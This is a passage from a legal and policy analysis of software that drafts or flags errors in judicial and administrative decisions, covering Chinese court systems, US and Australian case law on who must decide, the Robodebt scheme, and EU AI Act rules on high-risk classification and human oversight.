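Chinese courts are now adding systems that help write judgments. In late 2024 the Supreme People's Court announced a national AI platform, which an official quoted in China Services Info's *China launches artificial intelligence platform to boost judicial efficiency* called a "legal assistant" for judges. Shanghai began with alerts for supervision and now also wants AI tools that help judges handle cases, according to 上海高院's undated tender, *上海“数字法院”（二期）-数助办案子系统建设项目采购需求*.

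Shenzhen's courts have a system that analyzes the facts and issues of a case, retrieves precedents and generates reasoning for the judgment. The Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025) reports that the courts resolved 87,000 civil and commercial cases in the three months after the system was introduced (July to September), up 31 percent. Judges handling these cases resolved an average of 49 a month, up from 33 the year before.

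If both increases use the same period as their baseline, about 12 percent fewer judges were handling these cases, so the software wasn't the only change in the courts. The figures also measure only speed, not how often the generated reasoning was wrong or how often judges corrected it.

Luo describes AI-written judgments as experimental but growing quickly. Judges in one Jiangsu court called their platform "multiple-choice justice" because it left them little room to insert their own views before finalizing the judgment. Such drafting software could also make deviation alerts less useful. If one program writes a draft from past judgments and another compares the draft with those same judgments, the second will rarely find a departure, even when both rely on the same mistake. An alert would then appear mainly when the judge had changed the draft.

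## Court rulings on who must decide: the United States and Australia

A Chinese judge who dismisses an alert may have to justify doing so to superiors who control promotions. In the United States, federal law protects administrative law judges from some pressure of this kind, and courts have ruled on how much pressure an agency may put on them for the sake of quality. The main cases date from the 1980s and concern human reviewers, so applying them to software requires some extrapolation.

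### Targeting the judges who granted most claims

In 1980 Congress told the government to resume reviewing disability judges' decisions on its own initiative. Lawmakers were concerned that judges overturned so many denials and that some did so far more often than others. The resulting program, known as Bellmon Review, led to *Ass'n of Administrative Law Judges v. Heckler* (1984), a case in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia.

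The Social Security Administration started in October 1981 by listing 106 judges, about 13 percent of its total, who granted benefits in at least 70 percent of their cases. It planned to have the Appeals Council check every grant they made. A judge could get off the list by keeping the Council's correction rate at 5 percent for three months in a row.

That test was hard to pass even for a judge who met the standard. Suppose a judge issues 20 grants a month (an invented figure), and the Council would correct 5 percent of them in the long run. The judge passes a month if the Council corrects no more than one grant. The chance of that is 74 percent, so the chance of passing three months in a row is only about 40 percent. The agency soon dropped this test and compared judges with a national random sample instead.

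A memorandum warned the judges of unspecified "other steps" if their performance did not improve. The judges understood this as a threat of disciplinary charges, and one testified that he felt compelled to practice defensive adjudication. Louis Hays, the official in charge, denied that the agency wanted fewer grants and said it wanted fewer errors. The judges pointed out that Hays's performance plan listed lower grant rates as an objective, and that he had received a better rating in the year the rates fell.

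The court said the early targeting was of "dubious legality". It found no evidence that any judge had knowingly given in, but thought the pressure may have influenced some outcomes in close cases. It concluded that the agency's focus on grant rates had "violated the spirit of the APA", the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions. The judges still lost, because the agency had already stopped selecting individual judges for review and the court saw no need for an order.

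The court was much less troubled by feedback on reasoning. In Fort Smith, Arkansas, where judges granted about 90 percent of claims, many decisions didn't make clear which factors the judge had considered. The agency sent the judges samples of their decisions with rewritten versions that reached the same result, and later trained two of the judges. An Appeals Council official testified that one improved markedly. A flag for a missing explanation resembles those samples, since the judge can add the explanation without changing the result.

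Claimants had more success in another case about the same program. In *W.C. v. Bowen* (1987), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, declined to reinstate the Appeals Council's decisions, partly because of the program's effect on the Council's impartiality. An agency that presses its reviewers toward one result may therefore have to defend the outcomes when claimants sue, even if its judges' own lawsuits fail.

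### Quality review, production goals and reversal rates

The Social Security Administration had a backlog of more than 100,000 cases in 1975 and responded by reviewing judges' work outside the normal appeals process, setting monthly production goals, and tracking how often each judge reversed a denial. Simon Nash, a Social Security judge in Buffalo, New York, challenged these practices, but the Second Circuit upheld all three in *Nash v. Bowen* (1989).

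The reviews were lawful because they concerned "dead" cases, which the agency had finished deciding. The court held that an agency may try to make its judges follow its reading of the law, as long as it doesn't directly interfere with "live" decisions outside the usual review by the Appeals Council. The court also accepted 26 cases every four weeks as a reasonable production goal, not a fixed quota, because the goal didn't dictate what any decision should contain.

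The court was more concerned about reversal rates. It agreed that coercing judges into deciding more cases against claimants would clearly infringe their independence. But the trial judge had found no direct pressure to keep to a fixed percentage, and an appeals court can set aside such a finding only if it is clearly wrong.

The Second Circuit also doubted that the APA protects judges' independence beyond its specific rules on tenure, pay and performance appraisal. The earlier court had described a broader but qualified right to independence. If the narrower reading is correct, a judge who objects to a flagging system would need to show that it breaks one of those rules.

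### What the two cases mean for flags

Insight flags drafts in cases that are still undecided. An agency probably complies with both rulings if it requires judges to look at each flag but lets them dismiss it. The judge still decides the case, and both courts agreed that judges are subordinate to the agency on law and policy. A flag that the draft cites an outdated regulation points the judge to a rule that already applies.

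Requiring a second person's approval is riskier, because someone other than the judge could delay a pending decision. Binding correction has the same problem. The agency can impose its view of the law on a judge, but according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, it does so through the appeals process after the judge has ruled. A program that forced a change before the ruling would bypass that process. Forced changes would be hardest to defend for findings of fact, such as whether to believe a claimant's account of pain.

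An old job description attached to the court's opinion goes further, barring anyone from reviewing a judge's decision before publication. Taken literally, that would rule out many of the checks the agency now runs on drafts. But it is a personnel document, not a statute, and was written when the agency belonged to a department that has since been renamed. The Second Circuit relied on the APA itself, quoting words that protect a judge from "supervision or direction". In the full provision, those words refer to supervision by staff who investigate or prosecute cases for the agency, so the provision may not apply to an office that checks drafts for errors and does neither.

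Logging dismissals is easier to justify. In *Heckler* the court held that merely calculating and keeping correction rates for each judge was lawful, and a record of dismissed flags is similar. But a supervisor who sees a dismissal before the judge signs the decision can pressure the judge about that case. An agency could avoid this by releasing the log only after it issues the decision.

Using the dismissal rate to appraise an administrative law judge would break federal law, which exempts these judges from the performance appraisals that other civil servants receive. They also get no bonuses or raises for performance. The decision writers who run Insight are not exempt, so an agency could lawfully rate them on dismissed flags. A writer who worried about that rating might change a passage that the judge would have kept.

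The dismissal rate could also be misleading. The judges in *Heckler* argued that the Appeals Council counted some of their grants as errors even though a federal court would have upheld them, because the agency did not follow every court ruling it disagreed with. A program built on the agency's reading of the law would flag the same kinds of grants as errors. A judge who correctly followed the court would dismiss those flags and so build up a high dismissal rate.

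Both cases also bear on which drafts a program should check. Hays had defended focusing on grants on the ground that claimants already appeal many denials, and the agency later focused on grants again with Insight. The court didn't hold that checking only grants was unlawful in itself, but it thought that randomly sampling both grants and unappealed denials was fairer and did not compromise independence. According to a GAO report on the later version of the program, random review after a decision delayed payment to some successful claimants by about a month and to others by several months. Software that checks every draft before the judge signs could avoid most of that delay.

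### "The one who decides must hear"

The rulings on independence protect the judge from the agency, while an older line of cases protects the parties from an official who signs a decision without considering the evidence. That line began with a dispute over fees at the Kansas City stockyards, which lasted eleven years and reached the Supreme Court four times.

In 1933 the Secretary of Agriculture signed an order setting the maximum rates that firms could charge for buying and selling livestock at the Kansas City stockyards. The order recited "careful consideration of the entire record". The firms alleged that he had neither heard nor read any of the evidence, and had learned about the case only by talking to department employees when the firms weren't present. The lower court struck out these allegations, but in *Morgan v. United States* (1936) the U.S. Supreme Court gave the firms a chance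 to prove them. The Court held that the order was invalid if an assistant had considered the evidence and arguments and the Secretary had not.

Later courts quote the opinion's sentence "The one who decides must hear." An official can hear in this sense without sitting through the testimony. As counsel pointed out in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Morgan v. United States* (1938), the earlier ruling let competent subordinates sift and analyze the evidence first. The official must then consider it personally.

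Software that flags errors in a judge's own draft easily fits this rule, because the judge has normally heard the case. A program that summarizes the file and drafts the ruling comes closer to breaking it. If the program only sifts the evidence, it does what the subordinates did. But if the official reads nothing except the draft, the situation is much like what the firms alleged, with a program in place of the employees. A standard statement that the official reviewed the whole record wouldn't settle the matter, because the U.S. Supreme Court held that an official's own account of the procedure is not conclusive.

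The 1936 ruling left open whether the Secretary could have handed the whole task to an assistant. If he could, the assistant would have had to make the order as well as conduct the hearing. An official can't hand the task to a program in this way unless a statute lets a program make the order.

### Why the rule is hard to enforce

The firms eventually questioned the Secretary in court, but in *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that this should never have happened. Lawyers had asked him at length how he had consulted his staff and studied the record, which ran to 1,340 printed pages plus thousands of pages of exhibits. They made much of a memorandum the Secretary had disregarded, in which one of his officials, after reading the proposed order, raised points in the firms' favor.

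The Secretary had dismissed that memorandum, which was in effect a flag on a draft decision. The Court compared questioning him about it to cross-examining a judge, which it said would destroy judicial responsibility. Judge Russell wrote for a federal appeals court in 1991 that later courts had consistently followed the ruling, with an exception for extraordinary circumstances.

A claimant who suspects that an adjudicator accepts every flag without thinking therefore usually can't question the adjudicator about it, even though the adjudicator must consider the evidence. Statistics may not change that. In a case about discipline at West Point, another appeals court refused to allow questioning of board members even though figures showed that the board very rarely ruled for a cadet.

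Software creates evidence that didn't exist in 1941. A log might show that an official opened a 900-page file for two minutes, or accepted eleven flags in eleven seconds. Nobody would have to ask the official what they were thinking. A court might still treat the log as a way around the ban on such questions, or refuse to make the agency hand it over. The ban also gives judges some protection when they dismiss a flag, since a losing party can't easily make them testify about why.

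The parties have a stronger claim to see a flag that adds evidence. When Social Security's Appeals Council based a reversal on its own medical staff's opinion, it first let the claimant comment and then put the opinion in the record. The court in *Heckler* was satisfied with this practice. Most of Insight's flags give the claimant little to answer, because they are based on the draft and the agency's own records. But if a program searched outside the file and flagged that a claimant appeared to be working, a judge who relied on that flag would be deciding on evidence the claimant had never seen.

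### Software from an outside company

An agency may buy a flagging program from a company instead of building it. American law treats delegating work to subordinates differently from delegating it to outsiders, and the main ruling on the difference is the D.C. Circuit's *United States Telecom Association v. Federal Communications Commission* (2004). The Federal Communications Commission had let state regulators decide in which markets telephone companies had to share parts of their networks with competitors. The statute neither allowed nor prohibited this. In *When and Why Agencies Must Decide for Themselves*, Stephenson (2023) recalls that the earlier cases seemed a confusing mess to him when he was a law clerk.

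The D.C. Circuit set out two presumptions for statutes that don't address delegation. An agency may delegate a decision to its own staff unless there is evidence that Congress intended otherwise. It may not delegate the decision to an outside body, public or private, unless there is evidence that Congress intended to allow it. One reason is accountability, because it is harder to tell whom to blame for a bad decision when an outsider makes it. The agency may still get facts and advice from outsiders, provided that it makes the final decision itself and doesn't merely rubber-stamp theirs.

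On this reasoning, a vendor's flag is advice if the adjudicator may dismiss it, but it looks more like the vendor's decision if the adjudicator must accept it, at least when the vendor wrote the rule behind it. Suppose a vendor programs its software to flag any finding that a claimant can lift more than 20 pounds when one doctor has given a lower limit. If the agency made that flag binding, the vendor would have decided that adjudicators must always follow the most cautious doctor.

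The agency could reduce the problem by writing the rule itself and paying the company only to turn it into code. The company would then have no real say over the outcome. This is harder with a language model, because nobody writes out a rule for each flag and the company may change the model in an update. An agency would need to lock the version in use and test each new version before making any of its flags hard to dismiss.

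No court applied this ruling to error-flagging software in the cases described here, and a judge might see a program as the agency's tool rather than an outside body. The ruling also concerns federal agencies, whereas Nevada's unemployment office, which uses a tool run by Google, is subject to state law on delegation.

### Federal guidance and judges' job protection

The Administrative Conference of the United States, which can only advise, adopted Recommendation 2021-10 in December 2021 after receiving Ho and colleagues' report on quality review. The Conference recognizes that checking decisions before an agency issues them allows errors to be corrected in time. But it warns that such checks must not interfere with adjudicators' qualified independence, and must respect the limits on private communications about a case and the rule that a decision rests only on the record.

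The recommendation supports using AI to help quality reviewers find possible errors, as long as the tools "support, but do not displace" the reviewers' own judgment. The advice relevant to adjudicators is that agencies should not use quality data, such as a dismissal rate, in ways that could improperly influence decisions or personnel matters. The Conference also wants reviews to cover the staff who help draft decisions, which would include the writers who answer Insight's flags before the judge sees them.

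Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025, has more force because it directs federal agencies. It sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal or similarly significant effect on someone's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before using it, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators, keep suitable human oversight, and give the people it affects a way to appeal. An agency's chief AI officer can waive some of these requirements.

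Whether a flag counts as a principal basis for a decision depends partly on how free the adjudicator is to dismiss it. A flag for a misspelled name almost certainly doesn't count. A binding flag on the date a disability began probably does, because the program's output determines what the agency pays. An agency might try to avoid the requirements by calling every flag optional, but if staff accepted nearly all of them, the flags would not be optional in practice.

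Administrative law judges may be less protected than they were in the 1980s. The court in *Heckler* was reassured by a statute that bars agencies from dismissing or disciplining these judges without first proving good cause to an independent board. In February 2025 the Justice Department told Congress that it considered the judges' layers of protection against removal unconstitutional and would no longer defend those protections in court.

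Losing the protection against removal wouldn't by itself repeal the ban on performance ratings, which is a separate rule. But judges whom the agency could remove at will would have reason to worry about a log of the flags they dismissed, even if nobody used it to rate them. In the earlier model, raising the personal penalty for dismissing a flag (*k*) from 0.2 to 0.5 would lead a judge to accept any flag with more than a 25 percent chance of being right, instead of 40 percent. An agency that wanted judges to dismiss flags honestly would then need to keep their names out of the log.

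### A tax letter in Australia

Australian courts have considered whether a result counts as a decision if a computer produced it and no official thought about it. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Full Court of the Federal Court of Australia ruled on a letter about a tax debt, which a computer had generated after a tax officer entered some details into a template. The letter stated that the tax office would accept about A$839,000 by a set date, and described this sum as including an estimate of the interest. Pintarich paid on time. The tax office later told him that he still owed interest and that it had sent the letter in error.

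Two of the three judges ruled for the tax office. They held that, in making a decision, a person normally reaches a conclusion through a mental process and then expresses it in an outward act. The officer had not considered whether to waive all the interest, so the letter was an outward act without a conclusion behind it.

Justice Kerr disagreed. He thought the legal idea of a decision had to keep up with automated systems, which now produce results without a human mental process. He was also concerned about fairness, because people can't safely rely on a letter from the government if an official can disown what looks like a decision when it doesn't match what the official had in mind.

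The disagreement matters for software that edits drafts. Suppose an adjudicator settles on a disability start date of March 1, and a binding check changes it to May 20 after the adjudicator has finished. On the majority's approach, nobody with authority has decided on May 20, so the agency or the claimant might argue that the start date was never validly decided. On Kerr's approach, the issued document would probably count as a decision. An agency could avoid the argument by sending the changed draft back to the adjudicator to read and approve.

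The case is closer when an adjudicator signs an AI draft without reading it. Signing is a deliberate act, and a court might infer from it that the adjudicator adopted the contents. But the tax officer had also started the process that produced the letter, and that wasn't enough to make it a decision. The majority's rule doesn't clearly help the person affected. Pintarich wanted the letter to count as a decision, and someone who receives a harsh automated ruling may want the same, because Australian courts will often review a ruling only if it counts as a decision.

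Parliament can settle by statute who must decide. Some Australian laws, including the one on social security administration, let an agency head arrange for computer programs to make decisions, which then legally count as the agency head's own. Such a law means the decision has a legal decision-maker, but it doesn't make a wrong result lawful.

### Robodebt

The best-known example of wrong results on a large scale is Robodebt, an automated scheme in Australia's welfare system. It calculated how much recipients had supposedly been overpaid, using what Zerilli and colleagues call a spurious method of averaging income. Courts found the scheme unlawful, the government paid compensation to many victims, and a Royal Commission, the country's most powerful form of public inquiry, investigated it.

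The averaging went wrong for anyone whose earnings changed during the year. Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half. Her annual income is A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. The program would treat her as having earned A$1,000 in each fortnight she was out of work, and calculate that she owed money.

An official who compared the average with her payslips would have seen the mistake. The scheme had removed much of the staff checking in earlier reviews and left recipients to prove that the figures were wrong. A human signature on each notice would have helped only if the official had looked at the payslips and been free to act on them. Officials instructed to apply the average would have signed the same debts. The checklist for automated death-benefit letters at Veterans Affairs had the same weakness, because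 it was based on the assumption that the software's rules were correct.

### When accepting every flag becomes unlawful

British and Australian law both limit how far an official may rely on a program, through rules against fettering and improper delegation. Officials fetter their legal discretion when they surrender it to a fixed rule or to someone else's judgment, for example by following a department's policy without thinking about the case at hand. Improper delegation is letting someone exercise a power that the law gave to someone else. In Britain, a minister's own staff may exercise the minister's powers, but outsiders may do so only if the legislation expressly or implicitly allows it.

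Zerilli and colleagues apply the principle against fettering discretion to programs that a department builds itself, and the principle against improper delegation to programs from outside developers. On this view, an official who blindly followed a tool like Insight would breach the first, while one who blindly followed a vendor's tool would breach the second. But an official who treats a vendor's output as a fixed rule breaches both.

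Neither principle applies to every flag. An official has no legal discretion over a claimant's insured date, so always accepting flags about it can't fetter discretion, though a claimant could appeal any wrong result as an error of fact. The risk arises when the law leaves a choice to the official or, in a looser sense, when the official must make a judgment, such as how much weight to give a doctor's opinion.

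A high acceptance rate doesn't prove that an official has stopped thinking. Suppose 95 percent of a program's flags are correct, and an official checks each one and always judges it correctly. This official has about a 1 in 8 chance of accepting 40 flags in a row. The chance of accepting 200 in a row is less than 1 in 25,000, so luck is no longer a plausible explanation. Either the program is more accurate than the agency thinks, or the official isn't checking.

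An agency could tell these apart by giving officials drafts that include a few deliberately false flags. An official who accepts the false flags as readily as the true ones is relying on the program. The drafts should come from closed cases so that a wrong answer harms no claimant. The test would also directly measure *b*, the acceptance rate for false flags.

It is uncertain whether a court would treat such habits as unlawful. Zerilli and colleagues studied policing, immigration, welfare and healthcare in six countries, including the United States and Australia, and found that unfairness caused by automation bias had not been a major legal concern in any of them. They expect more lawsuits over public-sector algorithms. They conclude that uncritical reliance probably breaches both principles, but they base this on general rules of British law, not on a case in which an official accepted too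 many flags.

The conclusion also fits poorly with their advice that organizations should bar people from interfering with a machine that clearly performs better. Officials would break the law by letting a program exercise a discretion that a statute gave to them, even if the program were more accurate than they are. An agency in that position would need either to have the legislature change the statute or to limit binding correction to points on which the official has no discretion.

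For other flags, a short written reason helps the official as well as the agency. Both *Pintarich* and the rule against fettering require a person to think about the point, and the reason is evidence that someone did. But if officials pasted in reasons that the program supplied, a court that noticed the same sentence in hundreds of decisions might conclude that nobody had thought about the point. The agency could also tell officials how often the flags are wrong. Zerilli and colleagues cite early evidence from simulated trials that warning judges about a risk assessment tool's low accuracy may offset some automation bias.

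## European rules on tools that check human decisions

The American, Australian and British rules mostly concern whether an official really made the decision. The European Union (EU) also regulates the software. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, places duties on organizations that build or use certain AI systems, and its data protection law restricts decisions that software makes alone.

The AI Act gives different status to flags from a checking tool that could lead an official to the same correction. Suppose a benefit agency in an EU country runs such a tool on every draft refusal before an official signs it. An official has drafted a refusal of sickness benefit for a warehouse worker with a back injury, on the ground that she can still work, and the tool compares the draft with her file. It might flag that the draft never mentions a specialist's report from March, show that officials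 granted the benefit in most similar cases, or predict that she can't work and recommend a grant.

### Which uses are high-risk

Annex III of the AI Act lists uses that normally make a stand-alone AI system "high-risk". An agency may still use such a system, but extra duties apply. Three entries matter most for adjudication:

- Point 5(a) covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits.
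- Point 7(c) covers systems that help authorities examine applications for asylum, visas and residence permits, and related complaints.
- Point 8(a) covers systems that help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to the facts.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) leave little room for the agency to argue that its tool checks the official's work and doesn't evaluate anyone's eligibility. They recognize that an evaluation of eligibility can also follow a preliminary decision. They also classify a tool that flags benefit applications for possible inaccuracies or fraud as high-risk. A case handler investigates each flag, but the flag itself can delay a payment or lead to a refusal.

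A high-risk system remains high-risk even if an official makes the final decision. The European Commission reasons that human involvement can't change a system's purpose. High-risk systems are also required to have human oversight, so a provider can't avoid that status by promising oversight.

If the worker appeals to an independent tribunal with power to make binding decisions, the tribunal would probably be a judicial authority, so a tool that checked its drafts would come under point 8(a). A tool for the agency's own internal review would stay under point 5(a). The guidelines exclude bodies that decide cases but aren't equivalent to courts from the category of judicial authority, so an EU counterpart of Social Security's hearing offices would be hard to classify.

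Some checking software may fall outside the Act. The Act defines an AI system partly by its ability to infer from its input how to generate an output, and the European Commission notes that not every automated decision-making system meets this definition. A program that only compares two dates under a rule that a person wrote may not meet it. Making the program's flags binding would not change this, because the definition depends on how the software works, not on how much power the agency gives it. A tool like Insight, which combined such rules with statistical classifiers, would be harder to exclude.

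High-risk status places most of the duties on the provider, usually the organization that develops the tool. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) lists the provider's main duties as assessing and reducing risks, writing detailed technical documentation, declaring that the system conforms to the rules and registering it. The organization that uses the tool, called the deployer, must among other things inform the people it makes decisions about and assign competent overseers. An agency that checked its refusals with a general-purpose chatbot could become a provider and take on the heavier duties.

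### Improving a completed human activity

Article 6(3) of the EU AI Act lets a provider treat an Annex III system as not high-risk if it meets at least one of four conditions and does no profiling. Two of the conditions cover narrow procedural tasks and preparatory tasks, such as sorting documents or checking that a form is complete. The other two are closer to error flagging. Condition (b) covers systems meant to improve the result of a previously completed human activity, and condition (c) covers systems that detect departures from earlier decisions.

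It is debatable whether a draft refusal counts as completed under condition (b), because the official hasn't signed it and the worker has nothing to appeal yet. But the completed activity could be the drafting, and one of the European Commission's examples supports that reading. In that example, after a judge finishes a draft judgment, a tool compares the draft with the case file and identifies factual questions it doesn't seem to address. The Commission would exempt this tool as long as it doesn't assess credibility, determine what happened or suggest how to answer the questions.

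The flag about the specialist's report closely resembles this example. It shows the official that the draft doesn't mention the report, and leaves the official to decide whether the report changes anything. The prediction that the worker can't work is different, because it answers the question the official has to decide.

Whether a flag may change the outcome is harder to settle. Under the European Commission's guidelines, an improvement should not change the rights, legal position or economic position of the people affected. But if a flag points an official to a specialist's report that persuades them to grant a worker's benefit, the worker's position changes. Read literally, the guidelines would exempt only flags that don't change anyone's position, such as spelling corrections.

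That reading doesn't fit the judge's tool, since a judge who has overlooked a fact may well rule differently after considering it. A more workable reading is that the tool may flag a possible error but may not supply a different result, and the official can change the outcome after examining the evidence. On this view, a program like Insight, which points to an inconsistency without proposing a correction, has a better claim to the exemption than one that rewrites the passage.

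The guidelines are stricter about asylum. They treat a tool as materially influencing the examination if it uses the substance of a pending case to highlight inconsistencies or to validate or challenge evidence. A tool that marks word-for-word differences between two statements can be exempt, but it loses the exemption if it labels a difference as a credibility concern. An asylum official's tool that pointed out an overlooked medical report might therefore be high-risk, while a judge's tool that did the same could be exempt.

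Timing may explain the difference, because the asylum examples mostly concern help during the examination, while the judge's tool runs after drafting. The guidelines have no matching example for benefit decisions. They give a general example of exempt systems that flag errors or contradictions in "finalized human work", which could mean a draft the official has finished or only a decision the agency has issued.

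How the agency organizes the work also matters. If managers told officials to hand in rough drafts and let the tool find the gaps, the agency would have difficulty claiming that the officials had completed their assessment. If a program had written the draft, as in Nevada's unemployment appeals, there would be no completed human draft to improve. Describing the drafting and checking programs as separate products wouldn't solve this, because the European Commission would assess them together if their joint output materially influenced the decision.

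### Departures from earlier decisions

Condition (c) covers a tool that detects patterns in decisions, or departures from them. The provider must not intend it to replace or influence the completed human assessment "without proper human review". That qualification matters because a flag marking a refusal as unusual compared with other decisions is obviously meant to influence the official. The European Commission accepts that such a comparison may inform a review that changes or replaces the original assessment.

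This permission applies only if the official has completed every necessary step of the evaluation before the tool compares the result with earlier ones. The tool may not work out criteria from those earlier results and propose a new assessment. It must also explain the discrepancy, so a bare warning that a result is unusual, like some of the alerts that Chinese judges could receive, would not be enough.

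For the warehouse worker, the tool could show the official five similar claims that the agency had granted and the evidence in each. The official would then have to look again at her medical evidence as well as the five cases, because proper review must cover what went into the original assessment. If the tool flagged 5 percent of 2,000 refusals a month and each review took 30 minutes (invented figures), the reviews would take officials 50 hours a month.

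It is unclear whether the agency could run this comparison before the official signs the decision. The Commission's examples for benefits and asylum both concern quality checks on past cases, and both exclude tools that propose outcomes in current ones. A case in which the official has finished the assessment but hasn't issued the refusal falls somewhere between the two. The exemption is most likely to apply after the agency has issued the decision, but by then the worker may already have gone without money and filed an appeal.

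The two conditions also differ oddly, because a tool may not provide a materially different result under (b), but its comparison may lead to one under (c) after proper review. The agency could therefore have more freedom to tell an official that a refusal is unusual than that it is wrong, even though an unusual decision may be correct and a common one may repeat an old mistake.

### Profiling claimants and officials

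An Annex III system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of the four conditions. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects of someone, such as their health, reliability or performance at work. The processing must involve a prediction, assessment or judgment about the person, so reading personal data isn't enough.

A program profiles the worker if it uses her medical history to predict whether she can lift boxes, but not if it only checks her date of birth against her file. Comparing her case with similar ones may or may not be profiling. Finding other claims with the same injury and legal question is close to a search, but grouping her with people who usually return to work within six months, to predict that she will too, is profiling.

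The ban on profiling also protects the officials whose decisions are checked. The European Commission describes a tool that looks for inconsistent hiring decisions and evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters who made them. That evaluation is profiling, so the tool can't use the exemption. The Commission's example of an exempt quality check on benefit decisions likewise excludes evaluating staff performance, for instance in annual appraisals.

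An agency that used its tool to rank officials by how often they refused claims would therefore probably lose the exemption. Such rankings can be useful, since the Beijing sentencing study found that only a few judges departed significantly from the average. The agency could still monitor these patterns, but it would have to meet the high-risk duties. The tool might also fall under Annex III's separate entry for systems that monitor and evaluate workers.

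Applied to the worker's case, the guidelines suggest the following results.

| What the tool does after the official drafts the refusal | Likely status |
|---|---|
| Corrects grammar without changing the content | Exempt |
| Points out that the draft doesn't mention the specialist's report | Probably exempt |
| Shows similar claims and the evidence in them, without profiling | Uncertain before the agency issues the decision |
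| Predicts that the worker can't work | High-risk |
| Recommends granting the benefit | High-risk |

### Who makes the classification, and when the duties begin

The provider first decides whether a tool is exempt. It must write down its reasons before putting the tool on the market or into service, and register the tool in an EU database. Market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce the Act, can review that decision, order the provider to comply with the high-risk rules, and fine a provider that misclassified its tool to avoid them.

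The guidelines may still change. The Commission published them for consultation in May 2026, and Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reported on November 20 that the Commission had not adopted a final version. Even the final version won't be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The high-risk duties for Annex III uses begin on December 2, 2027. They were due to start in August 2026, but EU lawmakers postponed them in a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, partly because the technical standards that providers could follow to show compliance were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one of the harmonized standards for the Act, on quality management.

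An agency has longer to comply if it starts using its tool before December 2027. Legal 500 explains that an existing high-risk system comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly after that date, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 regardless. An agency that launched its tool in November 2027 could therefore have more than two and a half years before the high-risk duties applied. Replacing the tool's language model might end that period early if that counted as a significant design change.

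### What Article 14 requires

If the tool is high-risk, Article 14 of the AI Act requires the provider to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to understand what the tool can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, and stop it. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse its output in any particular situation. The deployer must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

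Binding correction is very hard to reconcile with these rules. Suppose the tool recommends granting the benefit and has a "reject" button, but agency policy forbids officials to click it. The provider may have met its design duty, but the agency hasn't given officials the authority to oversee the tool.

However, Article 14 doesn't clearly require the overseer to be the adjudicator. The agency could let a quality team override flags and require the official to follow every flag the team leaves in place. The team could still reject the tool's output in a particular case, but the official responsible for the decision could not. Whether this was lawful would depend on other rules, including the national rules on fettering. The arrangement would be harder to defend for judges, because the Act's introductory recitals require final decision-making to remain "a human-driven activity".

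A comply-or-explain rule fits Article 14 much better, because the official can still reject the recommendation unless the required explanation is so long that doing so is impractical.

Article 14 also explicitly requires the provider to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, especially when the system gives information or recommendations for human decisions. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier point out that this puts the main burden on the provider, although much of the bias depends on how the deployer organizes the work. For example, the provider can put a warning on the screen, but the deployer decides how long an official has to check a refusal.

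Laux and Ruschemeier also question whether requiring awareness is enough, since an official can know about automation bias and still give in to it. They propose basing the Act's technical standards on current research into how people work with AI. For example, a standard could require providers to test whether officials catch deliberately wrong flags.

The duty to allow an override does little about missed errors. If the tool overlooks a specialist's report, the official sees no flag and has nothing to override. The duty to explain the tool's limits is more useful. An official who knows that the tool can't read handwritten notes has a reason to open them, but one who has been told only that it is "highly accurate" may take a lack of flags as proof that the draft is complete.

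### Green's objection to oversight rules

Ben Green, an American scholar of government algorithms, argues that rules of this kind can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and found two problems. The evidence suggests that people cannot do the oversight the policies expect of them. The policies also legitimize flawed and controversial tools, because an agency can answer criticism by pointing to the person who is supposed to catch the mistakes. When the tool causes harm, the blame can fall on that person instead of the officials who bought it or the company that built it.

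If 30 percent of the tool's recommendations are wrong and officials accept two-thirds of those, 20 of every 100 recommendations will lead to a wrong decision signed by an official. The agency could still tell the legislature that the tool's errors do no harm, because officials may reject any recommendation.

Green would require the agency to show, before adopting the tool, that using an algorithm is appropriate for the decision, and to provide evidence that people can oversee it in the way the agency proposes. The public could then review the agency's case, and the agency would need democratic approval to go ahead.

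Part of the objection is weaker against the AI Act, because human oversight is only one of several duties for high-risk systems. The provider must also manage risks, meet data standards, keep records and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy. A tool that was wrong 30 percent of the time might fail the accuracy requirement however well officials supervised it. But these duties, like Article 14, do not apply to an exempt tool, so the agency's own rules on answering flags may be the main protection against the tool's mistakes.

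Others share Green's doubts about individual overseers but would redesign oversight. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence*, starts from the possibility that overseers are incompetent or have bad incentives, and proposes safeguards borrowed from democratic institutions, including collective decisions, limited terms and a duty to give reasons. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), Sarah Sterz and colleagues argue that an effective overseer needs the power to affect what the system does, access to the relevant information, self-control, and intentions that suit the role. An official could meet these conditions with the whole file and enough time, but probably not with only a score to go on and a deadline to meet.

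The child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County are also evidence against a sweeping version of Green's first claim. They had access to the county's records and often departed from scores that were too low, though they did worse with calls wrongly labeled mandatory. Whether people can oversee a tool seems to depend on the kind of error and on what other information they have.

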